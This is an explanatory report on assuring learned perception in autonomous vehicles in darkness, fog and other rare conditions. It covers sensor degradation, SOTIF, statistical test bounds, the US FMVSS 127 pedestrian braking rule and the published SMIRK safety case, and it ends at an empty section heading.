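# Assuring learned perception in autonomous vehicles for night driving and other rare conditions

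## What has to be shown about a learned perception system, and why rare conditions make it hard

A vehicle that drives itself, or that brakes and steers to help a driver, needs up-to-date information about its surroundings. In learned perception, software trained on examples provides this by using camera, lidar and radar signals to identify objects, their positions and the road layout. Engineers adopted learning because nobody could write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian in a crowded street. But the software's behaviour depends on its training examples, and driving datasets often contain few scenes of darkness, fog or glare, and even fewer of a person lying in the road.

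Developers usually justify putting such a system on the road with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operational design domain (ODD) defines that setting by the roads, speeds, light and weather in which the system should work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off steering feature that works only on divided highways, with clear lane markings and at moderate speeds. A developer can shorten the argument by leaving night or fog out of the ODD, but the vehicle still has to detect when night or fog has arrived, which is also a perception task. The paper works through a case in which the software wrongly judges that the road meets the ODD's conditions, and the driver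 lets go of the wheel while the road still requires manual steering.

### From signals to objects

A camera focuses light onto a chip and records brightness and colour. Lidar typically sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar sends out radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and estimates an object's distance, direction and speed.

A neural network then processes these signals in layers. Early layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, and later layers combine them into cars, people and signs. Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction for a labelled example, a formula scores the error, and an algorithm uses the gradient of that error to shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training repeats these steps many times. Many current detectors also combine data from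 several sensors. *SARFusion* (2026), for instance, extracts features from images taken all round the car, encodes the lidar points on a grid seen from above, and keeps three sets of candidate detections (camera alone, lidar alone, and both together) so that the result need not depend on a sensor degraded by weather.

The system outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. The developer sets a threshold, and the system ignores boxes that score below it. A false negative is a real object that the system fails to report, and a false positive is a reported object that is not there. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, which are also harmful because unnecessary emergency braking can lead to a rear-end collision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues,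 2025) uses this hazard as its main example.

### What darkness, glare, fog and rain do to each sensor

Darkness mainly affects cameras, whose images lose contrast and gain noise. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) reports a sharp drop in performance for camera-only models on the night scenes of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. Lidar emits its own light, so in the same experiments it filled in the pitch-black regions while the camera kept the fine detail inside the headlight beam. Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlights also affects cameras most, since it can wash out much of the image.

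Fog affects cameras and lidar at the same time. It reduces contrast in the image and weakens the laser pulse on its way out and back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with graded fog, models the power returning from an object at distance R as proportional to exp(−2αR), where α increases with fog density. It defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. If fog dims laser light about as much as visible light, the echo from an object at half that distance falls to 5% of its clear-air strength. When visibility is 50 metres, this happens at 25 metres, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in a little over two seconds. Where the reflection from the fog is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar registers a false point closer than the object.

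Measurements on real roads in *MUSES* (2024), a multi-sensor dataset, show the same effect. An average lidar scan holds 62,862 points in clear weather and 41,377 in fog. The share beyond 40 metres falls from 12.66% to 3.28%, which reduces the number of distant points from roughly 8,000 to 1,400. In a simulation from *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), fog caused a lidar detector to make both kinds of error. Its range shrank as the fog thickened, and in the densest fog it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car.

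Rain is usually milder. In *MUSES*, it reduced the number of lidar points by about 15% but did not reduce the share of distant ones. Drops on the lens can still block part of a camera's view, and *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset from roadside sensors, shows even high-resolution lidar missing nearby targets in rain.

Radar performs best across all four conditions. *FogDrive* adds no simulated fog to its radar data, on the ground that there is no real failure to reproduce and a simulated effect would introduce an artefact. However, radar gives only a coarse outline of a scene. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that reflective surroundings bounce the signal along several paths, creating ghost targets, and that dirt on the sensor's cover weakens the signal.

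### Hazards without a fault

Most of these cases involve no malfunction, so they fall under ISO 21448 rather than the older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. It calls a circumstance that brings out such a hazard, such as low sun, a triggering condition. It also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether the system handles them safely.

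Track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, provide a night example of each. In the tests, described in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. They used four outfits for the dummy and three levels of street lighting. The table is written from the viewpoint of someone who had so far tested only with dark-clothed dummies.

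| SOTIF area | Night example |
|---|---|
| Known, safe | Dummy in black, no street lighting, Subaru Forester: the car stops every time |
| Known, unsafe | The same dummy and road, Honda CR-V on low beams: the car does not slow |
| Unknown, unsafe | Dummy in black with reflective strips on its limbs, Honda CR-V or Mazda CX-5: neither car slows, at any level of lighting |
| Unknown, safe | The same strips, no street lighting, Subaru Forester: the car stops |

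The area thus depends on the scene, the vehicle and what its developer has already tried. Much of the work under ISO 21448 is finding unknown unsafe scenarios, then improving the system or restricting its use. The standard calls for targeted tests of the known unsafe scenarios. For unknown ones, it recommends exploratory driving and long fleet trials, and the developer must show that the remaining risk from them is below a stated limit.

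The IIHS results also suggest that darkness should not be treated as a single variable with a steady effect on performance. With the dummy in white, the Honda cut its speed by an average of 95% at 10 lux of added light but only 62% at 20 lux. On an unlit road, the Mazda did better when the dummy wore the reflective jacket than when it wore black clothing, but at 20 lux it did worse. A developer who had tested only the darkest and brightest settings could not safely have inferred how the cars would perform at the settings between them.

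### Rare on the road, or rare in the data

Night driving is common. About 20% of US vehicle miles are driven between 6 pm and 6 am, a rough proxy for darkness, according to 2017 survey data in the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025). *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that 76% of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred in the dark. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but IIHS found that it has a negligible effect on dark roads.

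*DriveDiTFit* (Tu et al., 2024) lists the night share of well-known driving datasets as zero for KITTI, 9.9% for Waymo's, 11.6% for nuScenes, 19.0% for Zenseact and 40.4% for BDD100K. The shortage of night data therefore varies widely, and BDD100K has a larger share of night than real driving does. The shortage becomes severe when a developer needs a narrow slice, such as pedestrians at night beyond 50 metres, because each added restriction leaves only a fraction of the remaining data.

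A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses this idea to define a corner case as a new input and label whose probability under the training data is close to zero. For a model trained on daytime images, night changes the look of the whole image while the objects stay familiar. An unknown animal on a sunny road changes only part of the image, but the object is new. Under this definition, a condition stops being a corner case once it is in the training set, regardless of how dangerous it is or how often it occurs on the road. The paper gives the example of an earlier scheme in which a traffic jam was an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

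A dark-clothed person lying in a lane at night is rare in both senses. *Analysis of motor vehicle collisions with pedestrians lying on the road* (Maeda, Hitosugi and colleagues, 2019) found that people already lying down made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties in Japan from 2012 to 2016 but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths, with night-time over-represented. Recording more ordinary night driving would ease the shortage of night scenes but would add very few that show a person lying in the road.

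### How many failure-free encounters are enough

Suppose a detector meets n pedestrians, each encounter independent of the others, and misses none. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest miss rate that the run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the miss rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would be below 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the miss rate. Medicine has long used the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for n above 30.

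To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If one encounter in 500 is of the rare kind, random driving has to supply about 15 million encounters (30,000 × 500) to yield that many. ISO 21448 gives the same formula for distance. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the accepted rate of harm, where α is the tolerated chance of passing a bad system. With α at 5% and an accepted rate of one event per million kilometres, the system must drive about 3 million kilometres without an event.

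Even a good system can fail the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 30,000 encounters. A developer could plan from the start to tolerate one miss, but the test would then need about 47,000 encounters. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the developer may not extend a test after a failure until the system passes, because that raises the chance of passing a bad system.

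One way to reduce the driving needed is to split the rate of hazardous behaviour into two factors, how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Fleet records can supply the first, and tests that seek out or stage the condition can supply the second, which brings the 15 million back towards 30,000. This works only if the staged encounters resemble real ones. Another way is to use redundant sensors. If camera and lidar failed independently, and either alone could prevent the hazard, a miss rate of 1 in 100 for each would give 1 in 10,000 for both, and about 370 trials per sensor without a miss would be enough to show it. But fog degrades both at once, and dark clothing that is hard for a camera to pick out may also absorb the laser pulse. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten such approaches, found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them,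 and concluded that none can fully replace road testing.

### Why video frames do not count as trials

The bound assumes independent trials, so counting frames is not a valid way to reach 30,000. A pedestrian in view for three seconds, at ten frames a second, appears in 30 frames, but neighbouring frames share the same person, coat, street and light. A thousand such pedestrians would therefore supply 30,000 frames but fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Whether errors are independent also depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, argues that position errors from rain can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, whereas errors from the reflectance of an oncoming car's surface persist because the surface stays the same.

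*Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset recorded in artificial fog, grades difficulty by whole sequence because frames within a sequence are strongly correlated. In an example from outside driving, *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) reports a test of video-prediction models with about 27,000 trials drawn from 704 videos. Resampling whole videos instead of single trials widened the confidence intervals by a factor of up to 2.12. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so at worst the 27,000 trials gave only as much precision as about 6,000 independent ones.

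Frames are also the wrong unit for measuring harm. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of an unbroken run of missed detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could drive safely with a low detection rate if each run of misses was short. It is therefore sensible to treat a whole encounter as one trial, and to count it as a failure if a run of misses lasts long enough to be dangerous at the vehicle's speed. Encounters from the same street on the same wet evening may still provide overlapping evidence.

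### The curse of rarity, and two shortages

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity makes learning itself harder. Safety-critical events are so infrequent, and the possible combinations of weather, road and behaviour so numerous, that most data contain almost no information about these events. The problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

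Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns the gradient, which training estimates from a batch of examples at each step. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. Then an estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate from the critical examples alone, where p is the probability of a critical event. If p is 1 in 500, the factor is at least 500. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is true in terms of rarity, defined as −log10 p, but the factor 1/p is inversely proportional to the probability itself.

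It is less clear how far this applies to perception. The assumption about ordinary examples suits Liu and Feng's example task of training simulated traffic to provoke dangerous situations. But a detector probably does learn something about pedestrians at midnight from photographs of pedestrians at noon. For perception, Liu and Feng rely more on the size of the imbalance between common and critical cases, which they say often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for uneven data usually handle less than a thousand to one. Their source for the million-to-one figure is a 2016 study of how many miles it would take to demonstrate a vehicle's reliability, so the figure describes rare outcomes on the road better than it describes the contents of an image collection.

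That reference also shows how easily a shortage of training examples can be confused with a shortage of test examples. The two have different remedies. Training can use almost anything that improves the result, including extra copies of night scenes, daytime images darkened by software, simulated fog, or a model already trained on other data to recognise people. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among their remedies, and note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

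Test data must meet a stricter standard than training data. They must stay out of training, so the two uses compete for the same few recordings, and they must resemble the conditions the vehicle will meet. Staging rare conditions makes it possible to record more data. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) used a pedestrian dummy in a chamber that could produce fog with 20 or 6 metres of visibility, and rain of 16 or 98 millimetres an hour, on demand. But *Fog-FWL* describes the fog in weather chambers as spatially uniform, and instead uses patches of fog deliberately produced in front of the target, which weaken some laser rays more than others. Even a large number of tests in one kind of fog provides little evidence about performance in the other.

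Even if fifty examples were enough to train a model to reliably detect people lying in the road at night, a developer would still need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show, by testing alone, that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing a rate ten times lower would take ten times as many.

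## The US braking test for pedestrians in the dark

In May 2024, the US regulator NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded. A human drives these vehicles, and the system brakes only when a collision is imminent. The pedestrian requirement is pass or fail. A car drives towards a mannequin on a test track, by day and in the dark, and must not touch it. This test is far shorter than one with 30,000 pedestrian encounters, which no regulator could stage for every new car model.

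In its final rule, NHTSA (2024) cites 2019 crash figures as a reason for the test runs in the dark. That year, the fronts of cars and light trucks struck and killed 4,069 pedestrians in the United States, 3,131 of them in the dark and 767 in daylight.

### The dark runs

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR, the government's online edition) defines dark as ambient light of 0.2 lux or less on the track surface, excluding light from the car. A full moon provides roughly that much light, and testers can work under any phase of the moon. They test the car with its lower beams and separately with its upper beams, so a car that detects the mannequin only on upper beams fails. Three scenarios have a dark version.

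| Dark scenario | Adult mannequin | Car's speed | Distance 4 seconds before impact, at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Walks from the right at 5 km/h and would meet the middle of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | 67 m |
| Standing | Faces away from the car, a quarter of the car's width in from its right edge | 10–55 km/h | 61 m |
| Walking ahead | Same position, walks away from the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | 67 m |

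From four seconds before the predicted impact, the driver holds the speed to within 1.6 km/h and steers straight. Once the car warns or brakes, the driver releases the accelerator but does not touch the brake pedal.

In the crossing run at 60 km/h, the software has a little under two seconds to recognise that the mannequin is walking into the car's path and bring the brakes up to full force. The mannequin starts 4 metres to the right of that path and needs about 2.9 seconds to reach the middle of it, so it sets off when the car is about 48 metres away. At a steady deceleration of 0.9 g, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so full braking has to begin within the first 32 metres.

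Daylight testing includes these three scenarios and three more: an adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h, an adult whom the car would strike near its right edge, and a child who walks out from behind two parked cars. A car can therefore comply without being tested in the dark with a child, a hidden pedestrian or someone crossing from the left.

### Why the rule gives ranges

The rule specifies the car's speed as "any" value within a range. In US vehicle standards, this means the manufacturer must comply at every value in the range, and NHTSA chooses which ones to test. NHTSA can likewise choose the air temperature (0 to 40 °C), the cruise control setting and the lane markings, which can be absent or of any colour.

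US manufacturers certify their own cars before selling them, without knowing which speed NHTSA will later pick. Their safest course is to search the whole range for the speed at which the car does worst and improve its performance there. If the rule had named a single speed of 40 km/h, a manufacturer could have adjusted the detection threshold and brake timing until the car passed at 40, without finding out whether it also stopped from 35 or 55.

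Ranges offer no such protection where the rule fixes a value. In the dark tests, the mannequin is always an adult built to one federal specification, and it never moves faster than 5 km/h. The rule does not stop a developer from filling the training set with recordings of that mannequin on an unlit track. The detector would then improve on the test, possibly by much more than it improved at detecting real people.

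### What the test leaves out

Testers do not run the test in rain, fog or smoke, and they avoid driving towards a low moon. The track is dry and almost level, and the sensors and windscreen are clean. Apart from the test's own props, no vehicle or other object may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, and nothing may hang above it. This rule excludes parked cars, poles and signs that might make it harder for a detector to pick out a person, and oncoming cars in the next lane with their headlights on.

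On the road, the rule requires pedestrian braking to operate between 10 and 73 km/h, but only in the environmental conditions of the track test. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in heavy rain therefore does not violate the rule. If dirt obstructs a sensor, the car must detect the obstruction and alert the driver.

The rule has no test under street lighting, because daylight runs need at least 2,000 lux and dark runs at most 0.2 lux. Yet more of the 2019 deaths happened in the dark on lit roads (1,621) than on unlit ones (1,464). The fastest dark run is also only at 65 km/h (40 mph), while about 47% of the deaths were on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or more.

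The IIHS track tests suggest that a car that stops at 0.2 lux might do worse with more light. They also show that the result can depend heavily on what the pedestrian is wearing.

### The reflective-clothing experiment

The IIHS researchers drove at 25 mph (40 km/h), well within the federal speed range. Under 10 lux of street lighting, the Honda CR-V lost nearly all its speed for a dummy in white but did not slow for one in black with reflective strips. The Mazda CX-5 did not slow for the dummy with reflective strips either. People wear these strips so that drivers notice them, and a developer could easily assume that whatever helps a human driver also helps a camera.

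The Subaru Forester stopped for the strips on the unlit road, so the failure was physically avoidable. The other two systems may have learned from few images of people with bright bars on their arms and legs, or the glare of the strips may have hidden the outline of the body. Tests on finished cars cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The Honda's results under 10 lux show that a change of outfit can turn near-complete braking into none, which a test with one standard mannequin would not reveal. The experiment is not direct evidence that a car meeting FMVSS 127 would fail in this way, because no car in it reliably stopped for black clothing on an unlit road and then missed the strips. The Honda and the Mazda already had trouble with black, and the Forester handled both.

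### How much a clean set of runs proves

A car fails if it touches the mannequin once. Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to allow repeat runs, for example five passes out of seven, and pointed out that the federal standard for ordinary brakes permits several attempts at some tests. NHTSA (2024) refused that November, arguing that the two kinds of test differ and that a single-run requirement is practicable.

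Three scenarios and two headlamp settings make six dark combinations. If a car passes one run of each, and the six runs are treated as independent and equally hard, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39% (the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The car could therefore still hit the mannequin more than one time in three. A car that hits it one time in ten has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. If the test required only five passes in seven runs of each combination, that chance would rise to 86%.

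The requirement is much more demanding for the manufacturer than these figures suggest. To have a 95% chance of passing six single runs, a car must fail no more than about one run in 117. Demonstrating that rate on the track would take about 350 runs without a failure. The rule also sets no limit on how many times NHTSA can test a car, so a cautious manufacturer would aim for an even lower rate. Most of the evidence that a car complies therefore has to come from the manufacturer's own testing. Even 350 runs without a failure would show only that the car stops for this mannequin on a dry, empty track.

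### The evidence behind the rule, and the objections

Manufacturers disputed that cars could meet a no-contact requirement. In NHTSA's 2020 research, no vehicle met every requirement in the later final rule. One of the 2023 models the agency tested avoided contact at every speed in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, though not on every run of the hardest scenario. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, argued that one car passing some of the time did not show that the whole fleet could comply.

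NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the market average and that its makers had not designed it to meet the rule. It also cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided hitting it on every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. The agency noted that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, so it did not need a current car that met every requirement.

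These 2023 and 2024 results all concern braking behind another vehicle, which FMVSS 127 tests only in daylight. They are good evidence that the brakes and control software are adequate, but weak evidence about whether a system can detect a pedestrian by headlight. NHTSA had treated night as the harder problem in its 2023 proposal, which gave manufacturers three years to meet most requirements and four for the faster pedestrian runs in darkness. The final rule allowed five years for everything. The agency expected most of the improvement to come from software, with only 5% of vehicles needing an extra radar.

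The Alliance also raised the problem of variation. In NHTSA research with three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the timing of automatic braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time, which can be the difference between a near miss and a hit. NHTSA answered that the rule requires a car to avoid contact but does not prescribe when it brakes, and that manufacturers are responsible for variation among their own cars. It acknowledged that conditions on real roads vary in ways a federal standard cannot test efficiently, and said it had allowed for this when estimating the rule's benefits. A developer who cites a pass in a safety case has to make a similar allowance, with separate evidence for the conditions that the track test excludes.

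Manufacturers also objected that a no-contact rule would cause more false braking. They had asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h, but it refused. Their concern has some basis, because a manufacturer could lower the confidence threshold to detect more pedestrians in the dark, which would also cause more false alarms. The rule includes two tests for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying on the road, and then between two parked cars, and must not add 0.25 g or more of braking. But both tests take place in daylight and neither includes anything shaped like a person, so a detector that was too sensitive at night could pass the whole standard.

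### Where the deadline stands

The rule still requires compliance from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposed rule's publication to comment, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the decision were final.

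The agency's reason is that preliminary tests of 2025 models, carried out for the government's safety ratings, indicated that current systems have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The release gives no pass rates, so it does not show whether the typical car narrowly misses the night requirement or falls far short. According to a passage of the proposal that appears in Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article from the trucking press, manufacturers might also be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029, and so could not sell them.

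The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speed and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking as well, which suggests it does not consider the manufacturers' objection settled. Safety groups oppose the delay. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of driverless vehicles, since these also rely on automatic braking.

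A court could still change the rule. In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review it, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reconsidered the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Almost any new car on sale in the United States in December 2026 can therefore brake by itself, but no federal standard will require it to stop for a pedestrian in the dark until 2029 at the earliest. In 2024, NHTSA decided to add pedestrian braking to its safety ratings from the 2026 model year, but it later postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA,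 2025).

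## SMIRK: a published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Under FMVSS 127, most of the evidence that a car's detector works stays with the manufacturer. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, is a rare system for which outsiders can read all the evidence. The Swedish research institute RISE built it with industrial partners and forbids its use in a real vehicle. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They also released the software and 185 GB of simulated images. The safety case covers only the risks that machine learning adds and assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

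The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York. The developer defines what the learned component contributes to the system's safety, sets requirements for it, gathers data, trains the model, verifies it on data kept out of training, and tests it in the complete system. Each stage ends with an argument that links a claim, such as "the data are sufficient", to the documents that support it. There are 34 such documents.

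### Two hazards and a chain of checks

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on rural single-lane roads at speeds up to 70 km/h. Its ODD is small: clear daytime weather, sun overhead, headlights off, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a whole safety case, and found that the case was still large.

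A simulated radar tracks objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a detector, a small neural network from the YOLO family. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that it is physically plausible, for example that it is not floating in the air. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes these checks, and always at full force. If a check wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, SMIRK does not brake.

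In the first AMLAS stage, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing about unwanted full braking. This helps explain why the project put so much work into preventing ghost braking. The reasoning depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a driverless vehicle.

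### Requirements on the learned component

The team then set numerical limits for objects that the radar expects the car to hit within four seconds:

- Within 80 metres, the component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy.
- Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of them.
- Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images (0.1%).
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.

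The component must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and work for any size, clothing or upright pose. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road. The 80-metre distance is consistent with the four-second limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds.

The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted other limits from earlier research. They checked that SMIRK could meet the limits but did not derive them from a tolerable collision rate. Meeting all the limits would show that SMIRK meets its specification, but not that the specification is strict enough for real roads.

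The rule on five frames matters because a developer can infer little about braking from a 7% miss rate without knowing how the misses cluster. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.07^5, or about 1 in 600,000. If errors are fully correlated, so that the detector finds the pedestrian in all five frames or in none, the chance is 7%, or about 1 in 14. Five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

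The rule is also stricter than the 7% limit. At a miss rate of 7% with independent errors, the chance of two or more misses in five frames is

1 − 0.93^5 − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93^4 ≈ 4.2%

which is four times the permitted 1%. To comply, a detector can miss at most about 3.3% of frames if its errors are independent, and 1% if they are fully correlated.

### Data and training

The team required the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and defined each term. Complete data, for example, had to show pedestrians from every viewing angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, with some only partly in view.

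Scripts then generated the images. Eight human figures each moved through the same 616 scenes, and five basic shapes crossed the road in 20 scenes each. The team divided the data by figure and shape, so none used in training appeared in verification. Training and tuning used two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus a cylinder. Verification used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. The developers used the other two figures and two shapes in their own tests.

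This is a harder test than a random split, which would put nearly identical images of the same person in both the training and verification sets. But every image shows similar empty surroundings from a stationary car in the same light, and little in the background changes except the clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the model can learn about things that are not pedestrians.

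The team trained the detector from scratch in ten passes through the data. They set its confidence threshold at 0.448, where it produced the permitted 0.1% of false positives on a tuning set of 27,843 images.

The second network is the main part of what the team calls the safety cage. It performs out-of-distribution detection, which means checking during operation for input unlike the training data. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to rebuild images like those in the training set well, so a poor reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar. SMIRK gives the autoencoder only the part of the image inside the detector's box, and rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. The team switched the check off within 10 metres, where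 it was unreliable. They also had SMIRK ignore a rejected object for the rest of the encounter.

### Verification results

Engineers who had not worked on the model verified it on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
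| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are low partly because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that show one within 80 metres. Some false positives are real people, because the team counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A badly fitting box around a distant child therefore counts as a false positive, although braking would be the right response.

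The detector alone produced too many false positives, and the safety cage solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while their results tables use a 3% limit without explaining the change. With the cage on, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets only the 3% limit.

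The errors also clustered strongly. The detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those errors had been independent, about 0.002% of sequences would have contained two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times higher. That is almost equal to the miss rate, as it would be if the errors were fully correlated. The figure of 1 in 600,000 would therefore be badly wrong for a system like SMIRK.

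### Which pedestrians the safety cage rejects

The team also scored the detector on slices of the verification data, which are named subsets such as children or people near the edge of the image. The percentages below are shares of the images that show a pedestrian.

| Slice | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
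| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 (0.1%) | 45 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where SMIRK has the least time to recover. The construction worker accounts for 92% of them, probably because his work clothes look unlike the three outfits in the training data. An autoencoder measures only how unfamiliar something looks, so it cannot distinguish an unusually dressed person from an object. With a higher rejection threshold, the cage would accept more pedestrians but also more cubes.

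The miss rate for the construction worker appears to exceed the team's own 7% limit. All three figures followed the same routes, so each should account for about 28,950 of the close-range images. The child accounts for 249 of the 2,927 close-range misses and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. That is a miss rate of about 9%, although the average over the three figures is well below the limit.

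Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome slice and examined them most closely. They showed that the results for children met the limits. Ninety-three per cent of the misses for the child were beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in fewer than 1% of images.

People cut off by the edge of the image had the highest miss rate, at 22% with the cage. They appear in only 0.5% of the pedestrian images, so they barely affect the average. But they include people just stepping into view, for whom the car may have the least time to brake.

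Permanent rejection makes the cage's mistakes more dangerous. The team adopted it because a simulated scene contains only one object, which should not change from a cube into a person. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian in a single frame at 45 metres, SMIRK will not brake for that person even if every later frame looks normal.

### Tests of the whole system

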